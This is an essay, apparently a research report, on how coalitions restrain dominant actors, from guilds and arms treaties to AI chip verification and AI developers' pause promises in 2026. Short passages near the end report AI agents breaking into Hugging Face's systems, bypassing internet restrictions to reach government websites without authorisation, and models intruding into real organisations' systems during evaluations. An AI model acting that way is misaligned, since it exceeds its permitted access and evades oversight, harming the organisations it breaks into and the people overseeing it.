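A boycott tempts merchants to break it. While everyone stays away, the first merchant to return is worth 99.5 a year to the ruler, about two hundred times what the hundredth was worth before the boycott, so the ruler can offer him very good terms. In the original theory, a guild must both announce the boycott, so that everyone knows when to stop trading, and punish members who break it.

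The ruler could gain from this too, because more merchants came to his port when he had too much to lose by breaking his promise. Greif and colleagues conclude that guilds emerged in the late Middle Ages to let rulers make believable promises of security, and that the guilds changed in response to crises.

The embargoes of Bruges, the great market of Flanders, show why discipline among merchants might matter. In 1280 German merchants who complained of mistreatment moved their business to nearby Aardenburg. They returned two years later after receiving new promises, but left again in 1307. By 1358 they belonged to the Hanseatic League, an association of mostly German trading towns, which put an embargo on all of Flanders and threatened to expel any member town that broke it. Bruges offered Cologne special privileges to break the embargo, but Cologne refused. In 1360 the merchants returned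 with their rights confirmed and extended.

Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, dispute part of this theory. They argue that a guild needed to be able to restrict its membership but did not need to punish embargo-breakers.

That power also harmed people outside the guilds. The economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie has gathered evidence that many European guilds charged entry fees, kept out Jews, women and poorer traders, and paid rulers for exclusive trading rights. A modern competition authority would call much of this a cartel. She also argues that rulers could protect merchants who belonged to no guild, which would make the closed membership harder to excuse. Her evidence shows that merchants who could credibly threaten to leave asked for more than safety, and that some of what they got came at outsiders' expense. It does not show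 that embargoes failed to restrain rulers.

The dispute over the Maghribi traders is less settled. They were Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean, and many of their letters survived in a Cairo synagogue. They risked being cheated by their agents in distant ports, and Greif reads the letters as evidence of a coalition whose members all stopped doing business with any agent who cheated one of them. Ogilvie and Jeremy Edwards answer that the letters show merchants going to court and contain few convincing examples of a boycott by the whole group. Greif published a reply in 2008 subtitled "Refuting Edwards and Ogilvie". The scarcity of boycotts is hard to interpret, because the letters would contain few of them whether the threat deterred cheating or nobody ever made it.

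### Agreeing in advance on what counts as a breach

A guild could tell its members when to stop trading, but citizens often have nobody to tell them when to resist. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) treats the policing of rights as a coordination problem, in which people will act only if they expect others to act too.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a ruler governs nobles and townspeople, and each group gets 8 a year if he takes nothing from them. He now takes 3 from the nobles. Resistance succeeds only if both groups join, and each group that joins loses 1.

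| | Townspeople resist | Townspeople stay out |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobles resist** | Nobles 7, townspeople 7 | Nobles 4, townspeople 8 |
| **Nobles submit** | Nobles 5, townspeople 7 | Nobles 5, townspeople 8 |

If a ruler robs the nobles only once, the townspeople do better to stay out of it, whether or not the nobles resist. The nobles can see this, so they submit. But if the ruler may rob the townspeople next year, the townspeople have a reason to help the nobles now, because the nobles will remember who helped them.

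The townspeople may decide to help if they consider later years. Suppose the ruler behaves from then on if they help now, but otherwise takes 3 from each group every later year. Helping is worth 7 now and 8 in every later year, while staying out is worth 8 now and 5 in every later year. They should help if their discount factor is at least 0.25. If the ruler bribes them with 1 of the 3 he stole, the threshold rises to 0.4, which is still fairly low.

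The main obstacle to resistance may be doubt about whether others will join, rather than impatience. Suppose the nobles think there is a probability p that the townspeople will join them. Resisting gives them an expected 7p + 4(1 − p) this year and submitting gives them 5, so resisting is better only if p is above one-third. If the ruler takes another 2 after a failed revolt, p must be above 60%. But the townspeople may think that the tax was lawful or that the nobles deserved it, so a clever ruler will choose abuses on which his subjects disagree.

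Both groups therefore have to agree first on a public list of forbidden acts, so that each can expect the other to recognise a breach. The ruler can then expect this too, and Weingast argues that limits on power last only when officials find it in their own interest to respect them. He also warns that groups in different positions will find it hard to reach such an agreement by themselves. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, later examined more broadly how legal order arises, including where no strong government yet exists to enforce it.

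Magna Carta, which rebel barons forced on King John of England in June 1215, contained an unusually detailed attempt at such an agreement. Under the clause now numbered 61, the barons were to choose twenty-five of their number to guard the charter. Anyone who believed the king or his officials had broken it could complain to four of the twenty-five, who would ask the king to put things right. If he did not do so within forty days, the four would take the matter to the rest, and a majority could decide. The twenty-five could then seize the king's castles, lands and possessions with the help of "the community of the whole land", but they could not harm the king, the queen or their children. Once he had made amends, everybody would obey him as before.

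This is quite a good answer to the coordination problem. It defined a breach, named the judges, and set a deadline and a penalty, and anyone in the country could swear an oath to help. It also let the king regain his subjects' obedience by making amends. But the charter lasted only about ten weeks. John appealed to Pope Innocent III, who was by then his feudal overlord, and the Pope annulled it in August. Civil war followed, and the rebels offered the crown to the son of the French king.

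The committee of twenty-five was the weak point, because nearly all its members were John's opponents and he could treat their judgment as part of the quarrel. Several of the greatest lords stayed on his side, and the community of the whole land never acted together. After John died in 1216, the regents for his young son reissued the charter without the clause that entitled the committee to take the king's castles. Later versions, which English kings confirmed for centuries, also left it out.

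### What the four cases have in common

In every case, the strong man needed something from people who were individually weak. The hunter needed companions, the politician needed to live in Athens, the ruler of a port needed trade, and the king needed obedience and the income from his lands. His opponents could withhold or take away what he needed if they acted together before he had enough soldiers or outside allies to do without them.

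These groups also had a public way to decide when to act. The foragers shared a sense of what counted as boasting, the Athenians counted votes scratched on potsherds, a guild made an announcement, and twenty-five barons gave a ruling. Precise rules made it easier for people to coordinate, but foragers and Athenians could use their vaguer rules against a man earlier. Most of the penalties left room for peace afterwards: the jokes stopped, the exile came home, the merchants returned, and the king's subjects were to obey him again.

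Would-be rulers escaped these checks when they could divide the people restraining them or find support elsewhere, as Nicias and Alcibiades did by joining forces and John did by writing to the Pope. But the people restraining them could do harm too. Athenian voters could exile an honest man, and merchants strong enough to stop a ruler from robbing them could also keep poorer traders out of the market.

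## How rival states have limited one another

Independent states have no ruler above them, so the weaker ones have to restrain the strongest themselves. According to balance-of-power theory, when one state becomes strong enough to threaten all the others, they ally against it, or build up their own forces and copy whatever made it strong. European coalitions formed against Louis XIV and later against Napoleon. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz claimed that "hegemony leads to balance" in every century we know about, where hegemony means one state's control over the foreign policy of others.

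### How often balancing fails

Scholars had developed balance-of-power theory to explain modern Europe and had tested it mostly there. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) therefore examined eight cases outside modern Europe. A companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), covers Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, Rome's constitution and empire, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

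The researchers asked whether power in each system stayed divided between two or more leading states, and whether the threatened states had tried to keep it divided. They counted an action as balancing only if it aimed to check the state that might come to dominate all the others, so a king who helped Assyria against a local enemy was not balancing. The book's last chapter also counts how many decades a larger set of historical systems spent with one, two or several leading powers.

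Kaufman and colleagues write that the outcome in the eight cases was hegemony "over and over again". Wohlforth and colleagues argue that one clear counterexample would refute a claim about all of history, and that eight demolish it. That is fair, but eight chosen cases cannot show how often balancing fails. A blog review, *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History* (2008), summarizes the book as finding that balancing played a role only about half of the time, though this figure is rough and second-hand.

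Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why balancing might fail, including free riding. Stopping a conqueror protects every state, including those that contributed nothing, so each would like its neighbours to do the fighting. The conqueror can encourage this by offering some of them a share of the spoils. Chinese kingdoms had combined successfully against two earlier contenders, Wei and Qi, but six of them failed to hold together against Qin, which conquered them all by 221 BC.

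States may also be slow to recognise the danger, or may guard against the wrong rival. Around 200 BC, several Greek states asked Rome for help against Macedon. Rome defeated Macedon and later came to rule the Greek states as well.

The third reason is that conquest can add to the conqueror's strength. In a system of seven kingdoms with one unit of strength each, one kingdom conquers three others. If it can use 80% of their strength, it has 3.4 units against 3 for the remaining kingdoms combined, so even a perfect alliance among them comes too late. If it can use only 20%, it has 1.6, and the other three can still stop it.

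Wohlforth and colleagues conclude that hegemony was likely when a rising state could administer what it conquered and no new powers entered from outside. Europe avoided the second condition because Russia and later the United States joined from its edges. An AI developer would meet both conditions if its lead brought in enough money to extend that lead and newcomers could not afford to enter the industry.

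Some scholars defend a milder version of the theory. Paul, in *Restraining Great Powers* (2018), argues that states now practise "soft balancing", obstructing a leading state's policies without forming a military alliance against it. Critics cited by Kaufman and colleagues say this is ordinary diplomatic friction under a new name. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a review of four books on the subject, argues that only a weak form of the theory can survive, in which states try to balance but may well fail.

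### Why a leading state might limit itself

The strongest state sometimes accepts limits that nobody could impose on it. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry, in *After Victory* (2001), explains this as a bargain. A state that has just won a great war could dominate the others, but holding them down would take resources, and its advantage will not last. It can instead limit its own power in return for weaker states' cooperation (self-binding), and so secure an order that will still suit it after it declines.

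A small example with invented numbers shows how a leading state's choice between domination and a shared order depends on when it expects to decline. Domination brings the leader 10 a year and costs 3 to enforce, leaving 7. After it declines, it will get only 4 a year. A shared order would give it 6 every year. If it expects to decline in five years, it should choose the shared order if its discount factor is above about 0.80. If it expects to decline in twenty years, the threshold rises to about 0.95. If it expects never to decline, it should reject the shared order whatever its discount factor.

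Ikenberry compares three settlements:

- In 1815 Britain handed back many of the colonies it had captured during the wars with France and agreed to consult the other great powers. It received an alliance against renewed French aggression and a continent that no single state controlled.
- In 1919 President Woodrow Wilson offered to put American power inside a League of Nations, whose members would protect one another against attack. He wanted Europe to accept a peace built on American principles. The US Senate refused to approve the treaty, and the United States never joined.
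- After 1945 the United States accepted shared rules on money and trade, and in 1949 it promised to treat an attack on its European allies as an attack on itself. It received military bases, open markets and its allies' acceptance of American leadership.

Ikenberry thinks democracies can make such promises more believable, because allies can see how a democracy makes decisions and can lobby it. But the Senate's vote shows that a democracy's leader may be unable to keep his promises.

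A more serious objection is that strong states keep these limits only while it suits them. In 1971 the United States stopped exchanging other governments' dollars for gold, breaking a central promise of the post-war monetary system. In 2003 it invaded Iraq without the Security Council's authorisation. Fear of the Soviet army also gave its allies a reason to cooperate after 1945, so institutions may explain less of that cooperation. But the alliance outlived the Soviet Union, which is hard to explain by the Soviet threat alone. Self-binding seems to discourage states from breaking promises without reliably preventing it. It also suits a leader that has passed its peak much better than one that expects its lead to keep growing, as an AI developer might.

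### Fixed ratios of battleships

Rivals of comparable strength can also agree on how strong each may be. In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning expensive new fleets. At a conference in Washington that November, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to scrap thirty American ships, some of them still under construction, and named the British and Japanese ships that should go too. The treaty that five states signed in February 1922 limited their capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, as follows:

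| State | Capital ships allowed, in tons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

Japan had asked for 70% of the American total, but American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew it would settle for 60%. In exchange for accepting the lower figure, Japan obtained a ban on new fortifications at American and British bases across much of the western Pacific. Because the American and British navies also had other oceans to guard, Japan remained very strong in its own waters.

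The treaty froze this ranking and, with a few exceptions, stopped the building of capital ships for ten years. It provided for no inspectors, but each state had to tell the others when it began a replacement ship, and spies could watch the yards where battleships took years to build. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit how many a state could build. The states promptly competed in cruisers, and Italy and Japan built some that exceeded the weight limit. The three largest navies had to negotiate another treaty in 1930 to cap their cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

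Many Japanese officers resented the lower ratio from the start. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave, and it later walked out of talks when the others refused it equality. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Within a year Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice as heavy as the treaty would have allowed, and it hid the work behind screens. The agreement had saved its members a great deal of money for more than a decade, but it could not restrain a member that no longer accepted its lower ratio. The long notice period did at least give the others time to start building.

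### Inspectors at missile sites

The Soviet Union and the United States went further in December 1987, when they agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A complete ban is easier to check than a ratio, because finding a single missile of the forbidden type proves a breach.

Each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and sites. Inspectors visited the sites to check the lists, watched the other side burn, crush or blow up the missiles, and returned to confirm that the sites were no longer in use. They could also visit listed sites at short notice. A team gave at least sixteen hours' warning but named the site only after landing, and its hosts then had nine hours to take it there. Each side could make twenty such visits a year for three years, then fifteen a year for five years and ten a year for another five. Inspectors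 also kept a permanent watch outside one factory in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah.

By the 1991 deadline, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, for a total of 2,692. Each country could keep the nuclear warheads it had removed from the missiles.

The right to inspect ended in 2001, although the ban had no end date. From then on, verification relied on satellites and other national intelligence. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violations too. Without inspections, neither country had a routine way to settle the dispute. The United States withdrew in August 2019, ending a ban that had lasted 31 years. American officials had also complained that China, which had never been a party, was free to build such missiles.

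*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites the 1987 missile agreement to show that rivals in AI might also check each other. The agreement is good evidence that bitter enemies will admit inspectors, but it may be a weaker guide to AI because missiles are large and take a factory to replace.

### Counting chips instead of missiles

Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that, because AI models can be copied, even a state that had deleted every copy of a dangerous model might be unable to prove it. The largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett therefore wants governments to control training before such a model exists. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while running the finished model may take only a few.

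In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose attaching a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip. The processor could show outsiders what kind of work the chip had done without revealing the details, or block forbidden work. States could use it to cap the computing power, data or model size of any training run, so that none of them could gain a lead simply by spending more.

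Such a cap would lose its effect over time. Barnett reports estimates that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. At the low estimate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 410 in five years. At the high estimate, it would need about 28 in two years, few enough to hide in an ordinary building. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap and also restrict some research, which is much harder to monitor than a data centre. Military sites would also be hard to inspect, since a state may refuse to let rivals in even if it has nothing to hide.

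The chips would need guarding too. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one in every thousand finished devices to look for sabotage. If somebody had tampered with 1,000 devices, this would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. With 100 devices, the chance would be below 10%. This sampling may be good enough against a secret training programme, which needs many chips, but a single compromised device might be enough to smuggle out a finished model.

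Mutual vetoes would let each bloc of states switch off much of the others' AI computing power, for instance by withholding a digital licence that the chips need to keep running. Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use the veto often. Its purpose would be to give blocs that had fallen behind leverage to press the leader to slow down or share its technology. That would preserve the threat of punishment, which a decisive lead normally removes. But a bloc that secretly built a way around its rivals' veto while keeping its own would have the kind of power the scheme is meant to prevent. As a safeguard, each bloc could build a separate processor, and the chip would work only when the two agreed.

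States could also limit the lead directly, by capping any model's scores on capability tests or by requiring the leader to give others access to its best models. Neither would make states equal, because the state with the most chips could still run the most copies of a model. The leader would give up less under a narrower promise not to develop anything that would defeat another state's nuclear deterrent. But Aarne and Petrie point out that by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared, the states that had relied on this promise might be too far behind to respond.

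Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests giving states a reason to join by letting them import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their AI rules. The threat of being denied chips would carry weight because many steps in making them depend on one to three companies, whereas every item on the main list of controlled nuclear goods has at least six manufacturers. It would carry much less weight with the states that control the supply, so by itself the scheme would restrain newcomers more reliably than the leader.

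None of these systems is in place between rival states. Each would need things that do not yet exist:

| Proposal | What it still needs |
|---|---|
| Caps on training | Chips that rivals trust, in nearly all large data centres; a register of the remaining chips; checks on research |
| Mutual vetoes | A licence system that no bloc can evade or secretly misuse |
| Caps on capability | Tests that a developer cannot cheat |
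| Shared access to leading models | A trusted go-between, and a way to use a model privately without being able to steal it |
| Chip imports tied to certification | An international agency with powers of inspection, and chip-supplying states that submit to it too |

Even with perfect hardware, people would still have to do some of the checking, including inspectors inside AI companies who could notice research that uses few chips. States would also have to agree on how much computing power each may have. This would require a ratio like the 5:5:3 naval ratio of 1922, and China might resent one based on today's American lead as much as Japan resented its smaller share. Barnett adds that states expecting such a deal may stockpile chips before it starts, so a long public negotiation could make the eventual limits harder to enforce.

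## Promises between AI developers to slow down or stop competing

No treaty binds AI developers to one another. They make promises about racing in company policies, essays and posts on X. Many of these are conditional commitments, which are public promises that take effect or lapse depending on what rivals do. To be worth much, such a promise needs a trigger, a clear duty, someone to judge whether the developer has met that duty, and some consequence if it has not. Most promises so far have weak provisions for judging compliance and for imposing consequences.

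### A promise to help a rival

OpenAI made the most generous promise in 2018, when it was still a small non-profit laboratory. In its Charter, it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI left the details to separate agreements with each project, but suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

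OpenAI would have wide discretion because it would decide for itself whether a rival was close enough to AGI and had good enough values. Anthropic took in more revenue than OpenAI between July and September 2026 and presents itself as a careful company, but higher revenue does not show that it is close to AGI. No rival promised anything in return, so the clause was never a reciprocal obligation, and an outsider would have no obvious way to enforce it.

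Whether OpenAI still considers itself bound is unclear. In spring 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles that mention AGI only a few times in passing, according to TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct*. He also described OpenAI's early decision to restrict its GPT-2 model as a "misplaced worry", as Newswav's *OpenAI outlines plans to create superhuman AI* reports. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, discusses competition without mentioning the clause. The company now favours "a competitive AI ecosystem in which many companies can succeed". That is hard to reconcile with ceasing to compete in order to help one project, although a change of tone is not a formal withdrawal.

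The clause would end a dangerous race by putting the staff and chips of two developers behind whichever was already ahead, but this would also concentrate power.

### Pausing together after a failed test

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed a scheme in which one developer's bad news stops the others too. It has five steps:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
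2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Developers study the capability and put precautions in place.
5. They resume only when they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mostly in who judges the models and what happens to a developer that doesn't pause. In the weakest, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and the only penalty is public disapproval. In the second, developers agree in advance on when they will pause. In the third, one auditor tests every developer's models, and in the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause. They think the idea is promising but warn of practical and legal obstacles, especially competition law.

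The scheme's main advantage is that developers would agree on what counts as a trigger before anybody is angry. They would also have less reason to hide a failure, since reporting it would not let their rivals overtake them. But the other developers would have to stop work because of a problem in somebody else's model, and may well dispute whether their own work is "related". The leader is also likely to reach a dangerous capability first, and could time its announcement to stop its rivals when that suited it best.

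An incident in July 2026 shows what coordinated pausing would have changed. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Under the scheme, other developers would have suspended similar training and testing until they had dealt with the danger. OpenAI did pause training for two weeks, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (Kahn, 2026), published that August. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three intrusions by its models into real organisations' systems, and later a fourth, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. OpenAI's failure therefore prompted a rival to check its own conduct, which is useful but much less than a shared pause.

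### "If everybody else does"

Company heads sometimes offer a simpler bargain. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in an interview at Davos in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too.

A developer that promises to pause if everyone else does gives up almost nothing until all the others have paused, and they may be waiting too. If five developers would each join a pause with a probability of 80%, independently, all five would join only about 33% of the time. The condition is even harder to meet if states must join as well. *Governance of superintelligence* (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, 2023) argued that stopping the creation of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. On that view, a promise to pause if everyone pauses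 is unlikely ever to lead to a pause.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, attaches a different condition, saying that his company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, doubts that Anthropic would recognise that moment and act on it. He would like Amodei to answer the narrower question of whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. Rivals would learn from the answer whether such a bargain lacked only their participation or was not available at all.

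### Clauses that release a developer

A developer can also start with restraint and reserve the right to drop it if rivals go ahead. This is closer to tit-for-tat, a strategy in repeated games that starts by cooperating. The three best-known company safety policies all contain something like this, but their wording differs greatly.

| Policy | What releases the developer | What it may then do | What still restrains it |
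|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | A rival develops or releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards | Lower its own safeguards against that danger | It must confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025 version) | Other organisations do not adopt similar protocols | Hold off from adopting its own | Very little: it says only that adoption may depend on what others do |
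| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (February 2026) | Anthropic has no significant lead over a competitor | Continue development despite the risk | If it does have a lead, it must delay until it has contained the risk or used the lead up |

In each case the developer judges for itself whether its rivals have released it, and it faces no set penalty for judging wrongly.

Anthropic's clause has changed the most. In the first version of its policy, in 2023, the company promised to pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place. A footnote in the October 2024 version allowed it to consider weaker safeguards if another developer was about to create a serious danger without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge to pause, as Semafor reported at the time in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

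One participant in *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, works through an imaginary case. Anthropic is two months ahead when its arguments for a model's safety collapse. Under an appendix to version 3.0 it must "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or has exhausted its lead. The most it could owe is therefore about two months. With a rival level with it, it would owe nothing. (The participant also imagines the company losing perhaps $2 billion of its valuation a day, which would make even two months feel very long.)

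One argument for such a clause, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, is that a company that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. But Anthropic's duty to delay no longer applies in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

Release clauses can also let the least careful developer set the standard for the others. Suppose two developers have safeguards rated 8 out of 10, and a third releases a comparable model with safeguards rated 4. A developer with OpenAI's clause could lower its safeguards to just above 4 if it thought this would add little to the overall risk. One with a looser clause could go to 4 or below. OpenAI's clause at least slows the decline, because the company must publish its decision and keep its safeguards stronger than the worst performer's. None of the three clauses requires the third developer to do anything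 or automatically restores the old standard if that developer improves.

### From the employees' letter to the first essay

In 2026 the discussion moved from policy clauses to public appeals. In July more than 1,100 AI workers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help pace AI development, according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

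Days earlier, nearly every major technology company had signed another letter, which urged the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. OpenAI signed after a short delay, and Anthropic did not sign. The two causes are in tension because publishing models spreads capability beyond a few companies but also gives more people the means to ignore a slowdown.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed a plan for putting the slogan into practice. He considered it urgent because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. In 2023 he had thought a pause pointless, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from models that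 weak. He now believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. Each developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with access close to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own but only proposed the second, which needed other companies to take part and, for some forms of coordination, government support.

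The other company heads answered quickly, with varying degrees of commitment:

- Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," as Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* reports. He promised that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too.
- Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, posted that Amodei was right but gave no details, according to *Altman e Musk endossam fala de CEO da Anthropic* (2026).
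- Hassabis said that the direction was right but that the details still needed work.
- Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Only Altman matched something specific, which was openness to inspection. Nobody promised to train a model later or more slowly because Anthropic would do the same.

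Altman was more specific a few days later. According to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, he accepted that pacing meant going more slowly than OpenAI otherwise could, and said companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law to start. He thought the older safety frameworks focused too much on releasing finished models and too little on developing them. OpenAI had begun to write a safety case, an explicit argument that a step is safe enough, before any reinforcement-learning run that it expected to meaningfully raise a model's capabilities. He also did not want any single country or laboratory to accumulate outsized power.

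On 29 September the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. He called it "morally binding". According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, the accord is not legally enforceable and relies on the industry to regulate itself.

### A limit measured in perplexity

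On 22 November, OpenAI made its own proposal for mutual restraint. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), asked developers to adopt a common measure of progress and then agree on limits that none of them would cross until they could monitor AI behaviour better.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next (a token is a word or piece of a word), then over N tokens

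log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ,

and perplexity is the exponential of that figure. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, about as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better. On OpenAI's data, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). At about 0.76, a newer model began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities are roughly 2.7, 2.5, 2.1 and 2.0, so small changes in the figure seem to matter a great deal.

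This proposal would use a number as the trigger, which is much better than "close to building AGI". Developers would then have to wait for a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's step-by-step reasoning. Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) points out that Pachocki named neither the first limit nor a starting date.

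He acknowledged several weaknesses. Developers use different data, so their figures are not comparable. Step-by-step reasoning also makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a developer could respect the limit and still pull ahead by improving how its model reasons. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief also objected that laboratories' scores cannot be compared directly, and Google DeepMind researchers pointed out that a low score does not prove accuracy. OpenAI took its figures from its private code, so nobody outside the company can currently check them.

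Even so, publishing the numbers was something of a concession. Pachocki acknowledged that it gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and a company that only wanted good publicity might have kept them private.

### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's answer

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model learns from a very large body of data. Amodei considered six weeks substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues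 in its own systems.

He still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Instead he proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block a release, or even internal training, if they found the risk unacceptable. Unlike the voluntary promises, the law would provide a judge other than the developer and a consequence that the developer could not waive.

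Amodei wanted any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and to leave companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but asks who would audit the risk assessments and what would happen if they were poor. He complains that Anthropic, which asks for regulation, has already written one safety framework to satisfy a California law and another that it treats as the real one. Developers more reluctant to be regulated could certainly do the same.

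OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours later. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how much smarter AI may become than people, and asked for proof of adequate safeguards at each new threshold. They did not say who would judge the proof, and they proposed no penalty for going ahead without it. They announced no delay to match Anthropic's, but pointed out that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

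OpenAI's silence that day does not show that it refused, since a few hours is little time to rearrange a training schedule. But it announced more powerful models in the months after its September pause, according to Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza*. A headline on overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) dates the listing of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on a model marketplace to 18 November, though the page includes no confirmation from OpenAI. It is not known whether Google, Meta or xAI held anything back in return for Anthropic's delay.

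### Which pauses answered a rival?

OpenAI presented its September pause as evidence that it would make sacrifices for safety. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* objects that the pause followed a series of security breaches by OpenAI's own agents, which had reached a public chatbot through a gap in their internet restrictions and gained unauthorised access to government websites.

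| When in 2026 | What the developer held back | Why | Conditional on rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused training for two weeks | The Hugging Face attack | No |
| September | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Breaches by its agents | No |
| Late September | OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers' safety concerns | No |
| November | Anthropic postponed pretraining by at least six weeks | A higher safety standard, with no incident behind it | No |

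The August and September dates and reasons come from Kahn, Webtekno and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. No developer made any of these pauses as part of a bargain. Other proposals, such as limits on perplexity, did depend on rivals, but no developer had slowed down because of them by the end of November.

A pause after an accident can be sincere and expensive, but rivals learn less from it about how a developer would behave under a mutual promise, because the developer may have had to stop for its own protection. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of willingness to give something up first. It came eleven days after the company's record stock market debut, when new shareholders might have preferred speed. But only Anthropic knows how firm the November date was, and rivals gain from the delay whether or not they follow. In a repeated game, the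 delay could be the opening move of a cooperative strategy, but one move is not enough to tell.

### Does equal slowing spread power or freeze the ranking?

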